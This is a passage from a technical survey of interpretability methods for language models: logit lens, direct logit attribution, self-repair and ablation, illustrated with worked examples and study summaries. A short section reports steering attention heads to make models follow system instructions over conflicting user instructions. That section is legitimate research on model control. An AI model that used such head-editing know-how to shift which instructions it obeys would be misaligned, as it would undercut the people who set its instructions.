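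Activation patching gave some independent support for the lens result. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring one late attention head's activation to its value from an uncorrupted prompt moved the output away from the correct answer by 10 to 15% of the normal difference between the two prompts. Datta and colleagues place the head in the final layer, but they label it layer 32 and the model has 36 layers, so it may not belong to the block identified with the lens. They found the same late pattern in larger and instruction-tuned models.

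### Why a readout does not show influence

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the logit lens can help choose the layer for steering, although Barez and colleagues regard both lenses as decoding tools with little use for intervention. For five kinds of question, including arithmetic and word analogies, Billa measured how often the logit lens ranked the right answer first at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Billa then steered with a difference of means at each layer and measured the rise in the target token's probability. The rank correlation between the lens's accuracy and this rise was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the kind of question. Some of this correlation arises because both measures increase with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after controlling for the layer.

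Decodability was a much worse guide to where to steer. A trained classifier could separate the prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. The tuned lens was also a worse guide than the logit lens. The next table shows the steering effect at the chosen layer as a percentage of the effect at the best layer.

| Kind of question | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Tuned lens's choice |
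|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The best layers were all among the last few, where most of a change's effect on the output is direct. The logit lens uses the same direct path to the output, so it is a natural way to predict a change's effect there. The tuned lens estimates what the later layers will produce. That estimate can be accurate even at a layer where adding a vector has little effect on the output.

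This rule probably doesn't extend to steering in general. In the studies by Srivastav and by Tan and colleagues, steering worked at layers far from the end. Billa also steered refusal at the middle layer of a small Llama model, and attributes this to how well the refusal direction separates prompts there. But the factual prompts were also well separated at early layers, and steering failed on them.

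Billa also reports cases where the logit lens reads an answer well but steering does almost nothing. For questions about whether a number is odd or even, the lens was right up to 27% of the time, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. The steering direction ranked " odd" 13,440th in the vocabulary, so the readout did not depend on that direction. For gendered pronouns, the lens was right 50% of the time and steering added 0.012. Billa attributes the small increase to " she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. This isn't convincing, since a probability of 0.4 can still rise by 0.6, and probabilities near 0.5 respond most to a change in logit.

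A lens leaves out the later layers, so it can overstate or understate how much a state affects the output. Suppose the logit lens ranks " French" first at layer 15 of a 24-layer model given the Paris prompt. Removing the answer at layer 15 might change little, because later attention heads could retrieve it again from "Paris". In another model, " French" might rank 20,000th at layer 15 because the state holds the answer in a form that only the MLP at layer 18 can convert. Removing that information would ruin the prediction.

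## How much does each component contribute directly to a prediction?

The logit lens decodes the sum of everything added to the residual stream up to a layer. It can show that " French" became the top-ranked token at layer 20, but not which attention head or neuron put it there. Direct logit attribution splits the sum into each component's contribution to a final logit, or to a difference between two logits. The contributions add up to the model's actual output, and researchers can compute them all from one forward pass.

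### Splitting a logit difference

The method builds on the running sum that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors written at the last position, namely the token's embedding and the output of every attention block and MLP. To compare a token $w$ with a rival $r$, take the difference between their rows in the unembedding and fold in the scale $\gamma$ of the final normalisation:

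$$u = \gamma \odot (W_U[w] - W_U[r]).$$

This vector is the logit-difference direction. Under RMSNorm,

$$z_w - z_r = \frac{u^\top h_L}{s(h_L)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u^\top c_i}{s(h_L)},$$

and the $i$-th term is component $i$'s share. LayerNorm adds two details. Its centring step is linear, so it splits among the components too, and its bias adds a fixed amount that belongs to none of them.

In the earlier three-token example, " French" led " English" by 2 logits. If one attention block contributed 1.5 of those logits, it would multiply the odds by about 4.5, and everything else together would multiply them by about 1.6.

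In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) derives the same share for a single head. This share measures only the head's direct effect and leaves out anything the head changes in later blocks.

The logit lens at layer $\ell$ uses the same sum but includes only the shares up to that layer. Under RMSNorm, this partial sum ranks the tokens exactly as the lens does, but the probabilities differ because the lens normalizes by the length of the intermediate state, while attribution uses the length of the final state.

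Researchers usually split a logit difference into component contributions, rather than a single logit, because much of a single logit can be irrelevant to the choice between answers. In *Logit Prisms*, Nguyễn (2024) studied Gemma 2B, which uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. The embedding made a strong positive contribution, and the first attention block cancelled it with an equally strong negative one. Nguyễn attributes this to the shared vectors, which make every input token predict itself until something removes the effect. On the prompt "The capital city of France is", the attention block in layer 15 distinguished " Paris" from eight other capitals.

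### What the fixed normalisation hides

The shares add up only because they all use the same divisor, $s(h_L)$, from the finished run. A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of divisor can matter. Three components write $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the logit-difference direction is $u = (1, 1)$, and $\gamma$ is 1 throughout. The final state is $(3, 0)$, whose root mean square is $\sqrt{9/2} \approx 2.12$.

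| Component | Output | Share before scaling | Share after scaling | Logit difference without it, norm recomputed | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | −0.48 |
| All | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.41 | | |

Component 1 accounts for two thirds of the total, but removing it does not change the output. The state shrinks from $(3, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ without changing direction, and RMSNorm undoes the shrinking. Component 3 has no share of the total because it writes at right angles to $u$, but it lengthens the state, which raises the divisor for the other two components. Without component 3, the logit difference would be 1.90.

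The shares are still a correct division of the finished run's output. They fail as a prediction of what happens when a component's output disappears from the final sum, and the size of the failure follows from the formula. If $T$ is the total logit difference and $\rho$ is the old divisor over the new one, then

$$\text{true direct effect} = \rho \cdot \text{share} + (1 - \rho)\, T.$$

For component 1, $\rho$ is 3 and the two terms are 2.83 and −2.83. In a real model, where hundreds of components contribute, $\rho$ is usually close to 1. Even then, the second term can be large compared with a component's small share, because it scales with the total. If $\rho$ is 1.01, the error is about −0.2 for a logit of 20 but only about −0.035 for a logit difference of 3.5.

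In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error of the frozen-scale approximation in GPT-2 small. For every attention head, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they computed the frozen-scale share of the correct next token's logit. They then subtracted the head's output from the final state, recomputed the normalisation and recorded the actual change in the logit. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the actual change (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), which is a large error for such a widely used approximation. The test used single logits, though, and the formula above implies that the error should usually be smaller for differences between the logits of two plausible tokens.

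They also built versions of GPT-2 in which the approximation is exact. They replaced each normalisation's divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned after each replacement. The final models predicted text nearly as well as the originals, and their attribution error was zero. A control model that was fine-tuned but kept its normalisation had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone didn't help.

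Like component 3, some neurons act almost entirely through the divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which write in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, so their direct effect on the logits is minimal. But they lengthen the final state, which scales all the logits down and makes the model less confident. Attribution with a fixed scale gives these neurons shares near zero. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their average values, the model's loss rose, but the same replacement had no effect in the version without normalisation.

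### Heads, source positions, neurons and directions

Each block's share splits further. The share of one head, reading from position $t'$, is

$$\frac{1}{s(h_L)}\, A_{t,t'}\; u^\top W_O W_V\, x_{t'},$$

with the symbols as in the formula for attention heads given earlier. An MLP's output is a sum over neurons. A neuron with activation $m_j$ and output weights $w_j$ has the share $m_j\, u^\top w_j / s(h_L)$.

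The same arithmetic isolates a direction. If $v$ has length 1, the part of component $c$'s output along $v$ is $(v^\top c)\, v$, and its share is

$$\frac{(v^\top c)\,(u^\top v)}{s(h_L)}.$$

The factor $v^\top c$ measures how strongly the component writes the direction, and $u^\top v$ measures how much the direction favours one token over the other. With $v = (1, 0)$ in the example above, the three components' shares along $v$ are 0.94, 0 and 0.47. Component 3's total of zero is the sum of 0.47 along $v$ and −0.47 along $(0, 1)$. For the French direction, this calculation shows which heads and MLPs wrote it at the last position and how much that favoured " French". If $u^\top v$ is near zero, all these shares are too, even if later blocks depend on the direction.

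Nguyễn traced the France prompt through these levels. Most of layer 15's preference for " Paris" came through head 6, reading from the position of " France". The residual stream at that position is a sum, and its largest term was the token embedding of " France". So a single linear map, made of the head's weights and the unembedding, turned the country's embedding into a score for its capital. Nguyễn applied the same map to the embeddings of eight other countries, and each country's capital scored highest among the nine cities compared. This is good evidence that the map isn't specific to France, although choosing among nine cities is much easier than choosing among the whole vocabulary.

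For the prompt "7+2=", the MLP in layer 16 stood out. Most of its 16,384 neurons were inactive, and none of the active ones chiefly promoted 9. One separated odd digits from even ones, one promoted 7, another suppressed 7, and several had wave-like patterns over the ten digits. Added together, their effects were highest for 9.

Tracing a share back another step means holding more of the computation fixed. To trace a share through a head to the stream it read, Nguyễn treated the attention weights as constants, as Elhage and colleagues do when they save a run's attention patterns and reuse them. This shows what the head copied from " France", but not why it attended there. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) extends the accounting to that question. It writes both heads and MLPs as weighted sums of entries, which are source positions for a head and neurons for an MLP. It then passes credit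 back to the earlier components that produced the weights, as well as to those that produced the content.

### The heads that choose between Mary and John

The best-known application is to the name-completion task reused by several studies described above. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names. Over 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of them. The right name's mean probability was only 49%, since words other than names can also follow.

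Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output, only along its path to the logits, with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. All other attention heads kept their original outputs. If the logit difference drops, the head was directly supplying information about which name to choose. The replaced output could still pass through later MLPs, so "direct" is slightly broader here than in the formula for a share.

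Only a few of the 144 heads had large effects, all of them in the last three layers. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally lower the right answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's.

Wang and colleagues then used attribution to learn what the heads were writing. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding row of each name, which gives the head's contribution to that name's logit before the final normalisation. They had tried approximating the normalisation, but the methods were complicated and gave similar plots. On average, the three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

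Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's $W_O W_V$ as if the head attended only to that position, and unembedded the result. For the three helpful heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two opposing heads, the name was among the top five 98% of the time when the sign of the head's output was reversed. They call the two groups name movers and negative name movers, and speculate that the negative ones limit the model's loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

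The evidence for these five heads is strong because it combines an intervention with two measurements of what the heads write. It doesn't show that the model needs them, because when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads replaced much of their contribution.

Looking for large direct shares also identified only the heads at the end of the process. Four of the circuit's 26 heads, in layers 7 and 8, shift the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. These heads affect the answer without writing either name to the output themselves, so Wang and colleagues found them by patching the paths into the name movers' queries.

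### Credit goes to the last writer

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured how much each component contributes directly to a prediction in current small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts label short sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and end with an unlabelled sentence. They split the logit difference between the two labels into contributions from each head and MLP. To check the split, they compared the sum of the contributions with the model's real output and found an average error below 0.05.

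In Qwen3-4B with twelve examples in the prompt, the correct label led by 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 to this lead, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. Based on these figures alone, attention in the last six layers appears to account for nearly all of the lead.

Patching gave a different result. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty label-reading heads in the upper layers with their outputs from a matched prompt in which an example sentence had changed class. With rare words as labels, this moved the logit difference by 1.08, or 60% of the full difference between the two prompts. When they also held the inputs to the last six layers at their original values, so that those layers could not respond, the effect fell to 0.39. Nearly two thirds of the effect therefore passed through later heads and MLPs, and attribution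 credits that part to those later components. A component with a high attribution share may only be passing on an answer computed elsewhere.

The shares were also spread across far more heads in Qwen than in GPT-2 small. No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 directly. When the right label changed, it took 14 heads to account for half of the resulting change and 46 to account for 80%, so listing only the top few heads, as in the Mary and John study, would leave out most of it.

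### Checking attributions against grammar

In some sentences, grammar determines which earlier word the next word should depend on. After "A report about the Impressionists", the verb should be "has" because "report" is singular, even though "Impressionists" is plural. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* used such cases to test contrastive attribution, which explains why a model predicted one token rather than a specified alternative. In this example, GPT-2 small's logit for " has" was 3.1 higher than its logit for " have", and the method traced the difference to "report".

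Dividing a prediction among the input words requires an extra assumption. The simplest is that the stream at each position still represents the token that started there. Attention has mixed the positions by the later layers, so a second method estimates how much each word contributes to the content at each position. Suppose two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and the word "upon" makes up half of the content at the first and a quarter at the second. Then "upon" gets $10 \cdot \tfrac12 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 6$ logits.

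The study covered several kinds of grammatical agreement and the Mary and John task, in GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models. For each sentence, a rule marked the words that determine the right answer. The score was the reciprocal rank of the first marked word when words were sorted by attribution. Both versions scored consistently higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. Allowing for mixing helped most when the marked word was far from the prediction. The marked words also contributed less when the model predicted the ungrammatical form, which suggests that the attributions track something the model relies on.

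A high score shows that the attributions match a linguist's explanation, but the model may have used a different cue. The study dropped two datasets because sentences like "Many people have" contain two cues to the plural and the model could have used either. A method that always pointed to the grammatical subject would score perfectly, even on a model that guessed from the nearest noun. Deleting a word intervenes on the model, so that method's lower score doesn't prove it explains the model's behaviour less well. The paper recommends its own method as a debugging tool alongside others.

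### When instructions compete for a token

Splitting a logit into each component's contribution can help explain why a model disobeys an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that forbid a particular word. When the model obeyed, MLPs contributed 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit and attention contributed −1.2. When it disobeyed, the figures were 12.4 and −0.8. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups of prompts. Most of the difference therefore came from the MLPs, which added 2.7 more when the model disobeyed, while the change in attention added 0.4. These figures cover only the forbidden word's logit, however, and part of the MLPs' extra contribution may have raised competing words' logits too.

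In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) split the logit by source position instead. In their prompts, a system message might tell the model to answer in English while the user asks for French. The model is supposed to follow the system message, but often doesn't. For the first token the model was about to produce, such as "Je", they added up each head's shares from the words of the system instruction and, separately, from the words of the user instruction. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) had compared the two totals over all heads. The 2026 study compared them head by head and selected the heads in which the user's share was larger.

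In the selected heads, the stored value vectors were multiplied by 3.5 at the system instruction and by 0.25 at the user instruction. If the attention weights stay fixed, each instruction's direct contribution to a logit is multiplied by the same factor as its value vectors, so the direct effect is easy to predict. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Je" from the user instruction and −0.4 from the system instruction. After the edit, these contributions become 0.25 and −1.4, and the head's total contribution goes from 0.6 to −1.15.

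On one set of conflicts, the edit raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Across all the models and prompt styles in that benchmark, the rate rose from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. When the system message instead included a sentence telling the model always to follow it, the rate reached at most 32%, and the set of heads that favoured the user's instruction hardly changed.

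Editing every head worked slightly better than editing only the heads selected by attribution, scoring 83.9% on the same conflicts, so the large improvement doesn't show that attribution found the responsible heads. Outputs degenerated into repetition less often with the selected heads (0.02% of cases) than with all of them (0.29%). Zeng and colleagues also tried editing random heads and the heads that attribution had rejected, and the selected heads did at least as well as either.

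Selecting heads by logit difference might work better. If a head that attends to the user's words raises the logits of "Je" and "The" by 1.0 each, it doesn't favour French, but it can still qualify for editing because only its effect on "Je" counts. Its effect on the difference between the two logits would be zero.

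## Why can a direct contribution differ from the effect of removing it?

Suppose direct logit attribution finds that an attention head adds 1 to the logit difference between " French" and " English". If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the difference by 1. In practice it might fall by 0.1 or by 3, because later layers read what the head wrote and respond when it disappears. The change in a logit or logit difference $z$ has three parts:

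$$\Delta z = \Delta a_{\text{removed}} + \sum_{\text{later } j} \Delta a_j + N.$$

Here $a_j$ is component $j$'s share, computed with the original run's divisor both before and after the removal, and $N$ is the effect of the change in the final normalisation's divisor. Attribution predicts only the first term, while an ablation measures the whole sum. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls the other two terms self-repair when they offset the first. If a head's share is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

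### Contributions that later layers erase

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that later heads in a small four-layer model remove most of an early head's output. The early head writes a direction into the residual stream, and later components use it. Other heads then write its negative, which frees the direction for other information. To measure how much of the output remained, they projected the stream $h$ onto the early head's output $b$ and computed $h^\top b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when none of it remains.

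For one head in the first layer, the median ratio over 300 prompts of 1,024 tokens rose to about 1, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to nearly 0 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those heads erased the early head's output, and their own outputs had a combined median ratio of −0.903. So if the early head's output adds 1 to a logit difference, the six heads' output along the same direction subtracts about 0.9.

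Dao and colleagues then subtracted the early head's output from what the third-layer heads copy, but left it in place for the rest of the model, and most of the erasure stopped. Removing the early head altogether eliminates both its direct contribution of 1 and the −0.9 from the erasure, so the output falls by only about 0.1.

Attribution can therefore overstate how much the early head affects a prediction. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's top prediction was " bottom", and attribution credited the early head with a substantial share of its lead over " top". That share barely changed when the head received unrelated text of the same length, so it depended little on what the prompt said. Dao and colleagues chose this prompt and three others for being misleading, so the examples don't show how often the problem occurs. Across about 30,000 positions in ordinary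 text, however, the early head's share had a correlation of −0.716 with the share of the erasing heads' output that came from the early head.

In larger models, a layer can also partly cancel what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine between these vectors was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If the two vectors have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. When they scaled one layer's output up or down in the next layer's input, the opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion.

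Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer tended to cancel some of the main directions in a layer's output completely and strengthen others by about half. A direction found in one layer's output may therefore last for only one layer. They measured whole vectors, though, so their figures don't show how much of any token's score disappears.

### Components that take over

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct contributions with the effects of removal in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, on 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention layer and MLP, they calculated its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced that layer's output with one from other prompts and recomputed the later layers. The direct contribution was usually larger than the effect of removal. They had expected removal to lower the logit by at least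 as much as the direct contribution, since it could also disrupt later layers.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some later MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit on the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response, and nearly all of that response came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

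Removing a component can have the same effect whether attention takes over its role or suppression weakens, but the two cases imply different things about how the model runs when nothing is removed. The following example adapts two toy models from McGrath and colleagues.

| | Ordinary run | After removing the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | First adds 1, later component adds −1, total 0 | Later component adds 0, total 0 |
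| Backup | First adds 1, later component adds 0, total 1 | Later component adds 1, total 1 |

The first component has a share of 1 in both rows, and removing it has no effect in either. But under erasure its contribution never reaches the output, while under backup it supplies the whole answer.

Both occur when GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from sentences about unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had started to affect the output directly and selected eight "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the original name movers. The other four behaved differently on ordinary runs, and two of them copied both names about equally. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts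 of a network during training. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative name movers. These heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the right answer, the two negative heads lower its score by less. The backup heads, by contrast, contribute little on an ordinary run and start to promote the right name after the removal.

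Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside such special tasks. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens of ordinary training data for most of the models. Later components partly compensated for many late heads, but for the same head they might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons restored 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But the helpful neurons changed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't choose a short list of them to switch off in advance.

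Some repair happens even if no later component changes its output, because removing a head tends to shorten the final state and the normalisation then enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. The estimate is rough and probably too high, because they set each token's percentage to 0 if it was negative and to 100 if it was above 100. Values of −50% and 50% therefore average 25% instead of zero.

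### Larger models restore less

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separated these kinds of repair in larger models, again with the Mary and John task. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads that retrieve the right name caused 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs, and the rest from the normalisation.

They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough retrieval heads to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They repeated the removal while holding the main backup heads at their original outputs, and again while holding both the backup and suppression heads at theirs. A negative drop means that the correct name's lead grew.

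| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Drop in the logit difference | Drop with backup heads held | Drop with both kinds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 (0.71 with heads held) | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

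The three smaller models made up for the whole loss on average, while the three larger ones lost more than half of the removed contribution. The backup heads still mattered at 12 billion parameters, since holding them fixed raised the drop from 0.58 to 0.88. Yet the changes in the remaining heads' direct contributions, excluding suppression heads, added up to only 0.07. Some of these changes may have cancelled each other. The backup heads also affected the output through later components, and their direct contributions don't include those effects.

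The repair was weaker in the larger models partly because they had less suppression to release. On an ordinary run, the suppression heads took away about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. However, the study counted only two such heads in every model, and the larger models have many more heads, so it may have missed some suppression. Any missed suppression would change this explanation but not the drops in the table. The comparison covers one task and stops at 12 billion parameters, which is too little evidence to extend the trend to current frontier models.

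### Influence through later layers

A component can also have a large total effect but no direct contribution. In the Mary and John sentence, heads at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before. They can't directly affect the prediction, which is made at the last position, but the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that shift the name movers' attention carry the information there.

Wang and colleagues found that these four heads send two signals: which name is repeated and where it first appeared. The position signal had the greater effect. Altering the position information in the outputs of the earlier heads that detect the repetition lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the four heads' own outputs did.

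Makelov and colleagues describe the main part of the signal as turning attention away from either the first or the second name. A direction that turns attention away from the first name favours "Mary" after "John and Mary" but "John" after "Mary and John", so it can't work by promoting a particular token. Because its projection onto the unembedding is the same in both sentences, the difference must come from the later heads.

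For example, suppose a name mover head splits its attention equally between the two names and adds 2 logits to a name for each unit of attention. A direction at the last position is perpendicular to every row of the unembedding, so its direct contribution is zero. But it changes the head's query, lowering the attention score of the first name by 2. The softmax then gives the second name 0.88 of the attention and the first 0.12. The direction therefore raises the second name's logit minus the first's from 0 to $2 \times (0.88 - 0.12) = 1.52$.

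An MLP can also give a direction an indirect effect on the logits. If a neuron responds to the direction and writes towards " French", adding the direction raises the logit of " French" even though the direction doesn't directly favour any token. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers of Chinchilla 7B generally had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

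### Influence through the normalisation

The entropy neurons mentioned earlier act through the divisor of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the logits. Six neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into these dimensions. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons' unusually large weights suggest that they do something useful.

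Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its divisor fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in other models, the largest of which was LLaMA2 7B.

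In the example with logits of 5, 3 and 1 for " French", " English" and " spoken", suppose a neuron adds a vector to the final state. The vector is at right angles to the state, three quarters as long, and in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The state becomes $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ times as long, so RMSNorm shrinks the logits to 4, 2.4 and 0.8, and the probability of " French" falls from 0.87 to 0.80. The ranks stay the same, so a test that uses only ranks would miss the neuron's effect.

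One of these neurons is especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first half, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore normally lowers the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. On ordinary text, lowering confidence slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

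Attention heads in layers 5 and 6 that detect repetition raise the neuron's activation on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues made three of these heads attend only to the first token, the activation fell almost to its level on unrepeated text. The heads therefore affect the model's confidence through an MLP neuron and then the divisor, and their direct contributions include neither of these steps.

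### Is compensation an artefact of ablation?

Ablation, like very strong steering, can produce combinations of activations that no text would produce, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own results. They first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but then found that some of the repair was a side effect of the normalisation.

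They also found that the effect of ablating a head depends on the method. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens to which it contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the normalisation's divisor on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output from other text shrank the divisor on 91% of them. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

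Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why zero is often a poor replacement value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. Setting it to 2 on both removes the information about truth. Setting it to 0 goes past the false statement's value, so it strengthens the signal that the statement is false. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the true statement and the right answer on the false one.

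To avoid this, they moved activations gradually between the two natural values. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they first found one or two neurons responsible for over half of the model's preference between "true" and "false". They then changed those neurons and measured the contribution $E$ of other directions downstream:

$$E(\lambda) = o + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 on the ordinary run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the neurons have the values of the opposite statement. The intercept $o$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on those neurons, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the contribution responds to them. Of 81 directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these had a negative $\gamma$, so they opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the values in between fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. The normalisation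 explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked.

This is good evidence that compensation doesn't require extreme activations, although the combination is still unusual because a neuron has its "false" value while the rest of the model processes a true statement. Ahmad and colleagues also argue that self-repair is just the release of an opposition already present in the ordinary run. Their equation doesn't establish that, because a negative slope is consistent with both erasure and backup. With $\gamma = -1$, a component with $o = 0$ contributes −1 on the ordinary run and 0 at the midpoint, which is erasure, while a component with $o = 1$ contributes 0 on the ordinary run and 1 at the midpoint, which is backup.

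Compensation also appears under milder changes than deletion. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model to 4-bit numbers, leaving the heads active. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The researchers chose the rounding to be unusually damaging, so these figures don't represent normal compression. In an image model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations with unrelated changes of the same size. Compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, which suggests it isn't only a reaction to a large disturbance.

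Some of the relevant behaviour occurs without any intervention. The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured is present in ordinary runs, and Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary text. When researchers gave these backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names there too. This fits the idea that several heads can do the same job, and a later one does it if the earlier ones have not. So ablation probably distorts the amount of compensation, and can create some of it, but much of what it reveals comes from mechanisms that the model also uses without ablation.

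### Comparing direct and total effects

The same comparison works for a direction, as long as we compute its direct contribution and total effect with the same output measure and replacement value.

| Direct contribution | Total effect | What it may mean | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The direction promotes or suppresses tokens itself, or the later layers happen to produce an effect of similar size | Hold the later layers' outputs fixed and see how much of the effect remains |
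| Large | Small | Later layers normally erase the contribution, other components replace it, or the normalisation enlarges what is left | Check whether later components oppose it on the ordinary run, then hold them at their original outputs during the ablation |
| Small | Large | The direction changes later attention or MLPs, or changes the divisor, or the ablation has put the model in an unusual state | Hold the later layers fixed, then the divisor, and repeat with a value from a matched prompt |
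| Small | Small | The model doesn't use the direction for this output, it has another copy of the information, or several indirect effects cancel | Remove likely copies together, and try other prompts and output measures |

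## Can a gradient predict the effect of changing a direction?

With a gradient, researchers can estimate the total effects of many directions from one ordinary run and one backward pass, instead of running the model again for each one. The backward pass is the calculation used in training to find how each weight affects the loss. Unlike direct logit attribution, this estimate includes how later layers respond to the change. But the estimate is exact only for extremely small changes, and for larger ones it can be far too small or have the wrong sign.

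### One backward pass, many estimates

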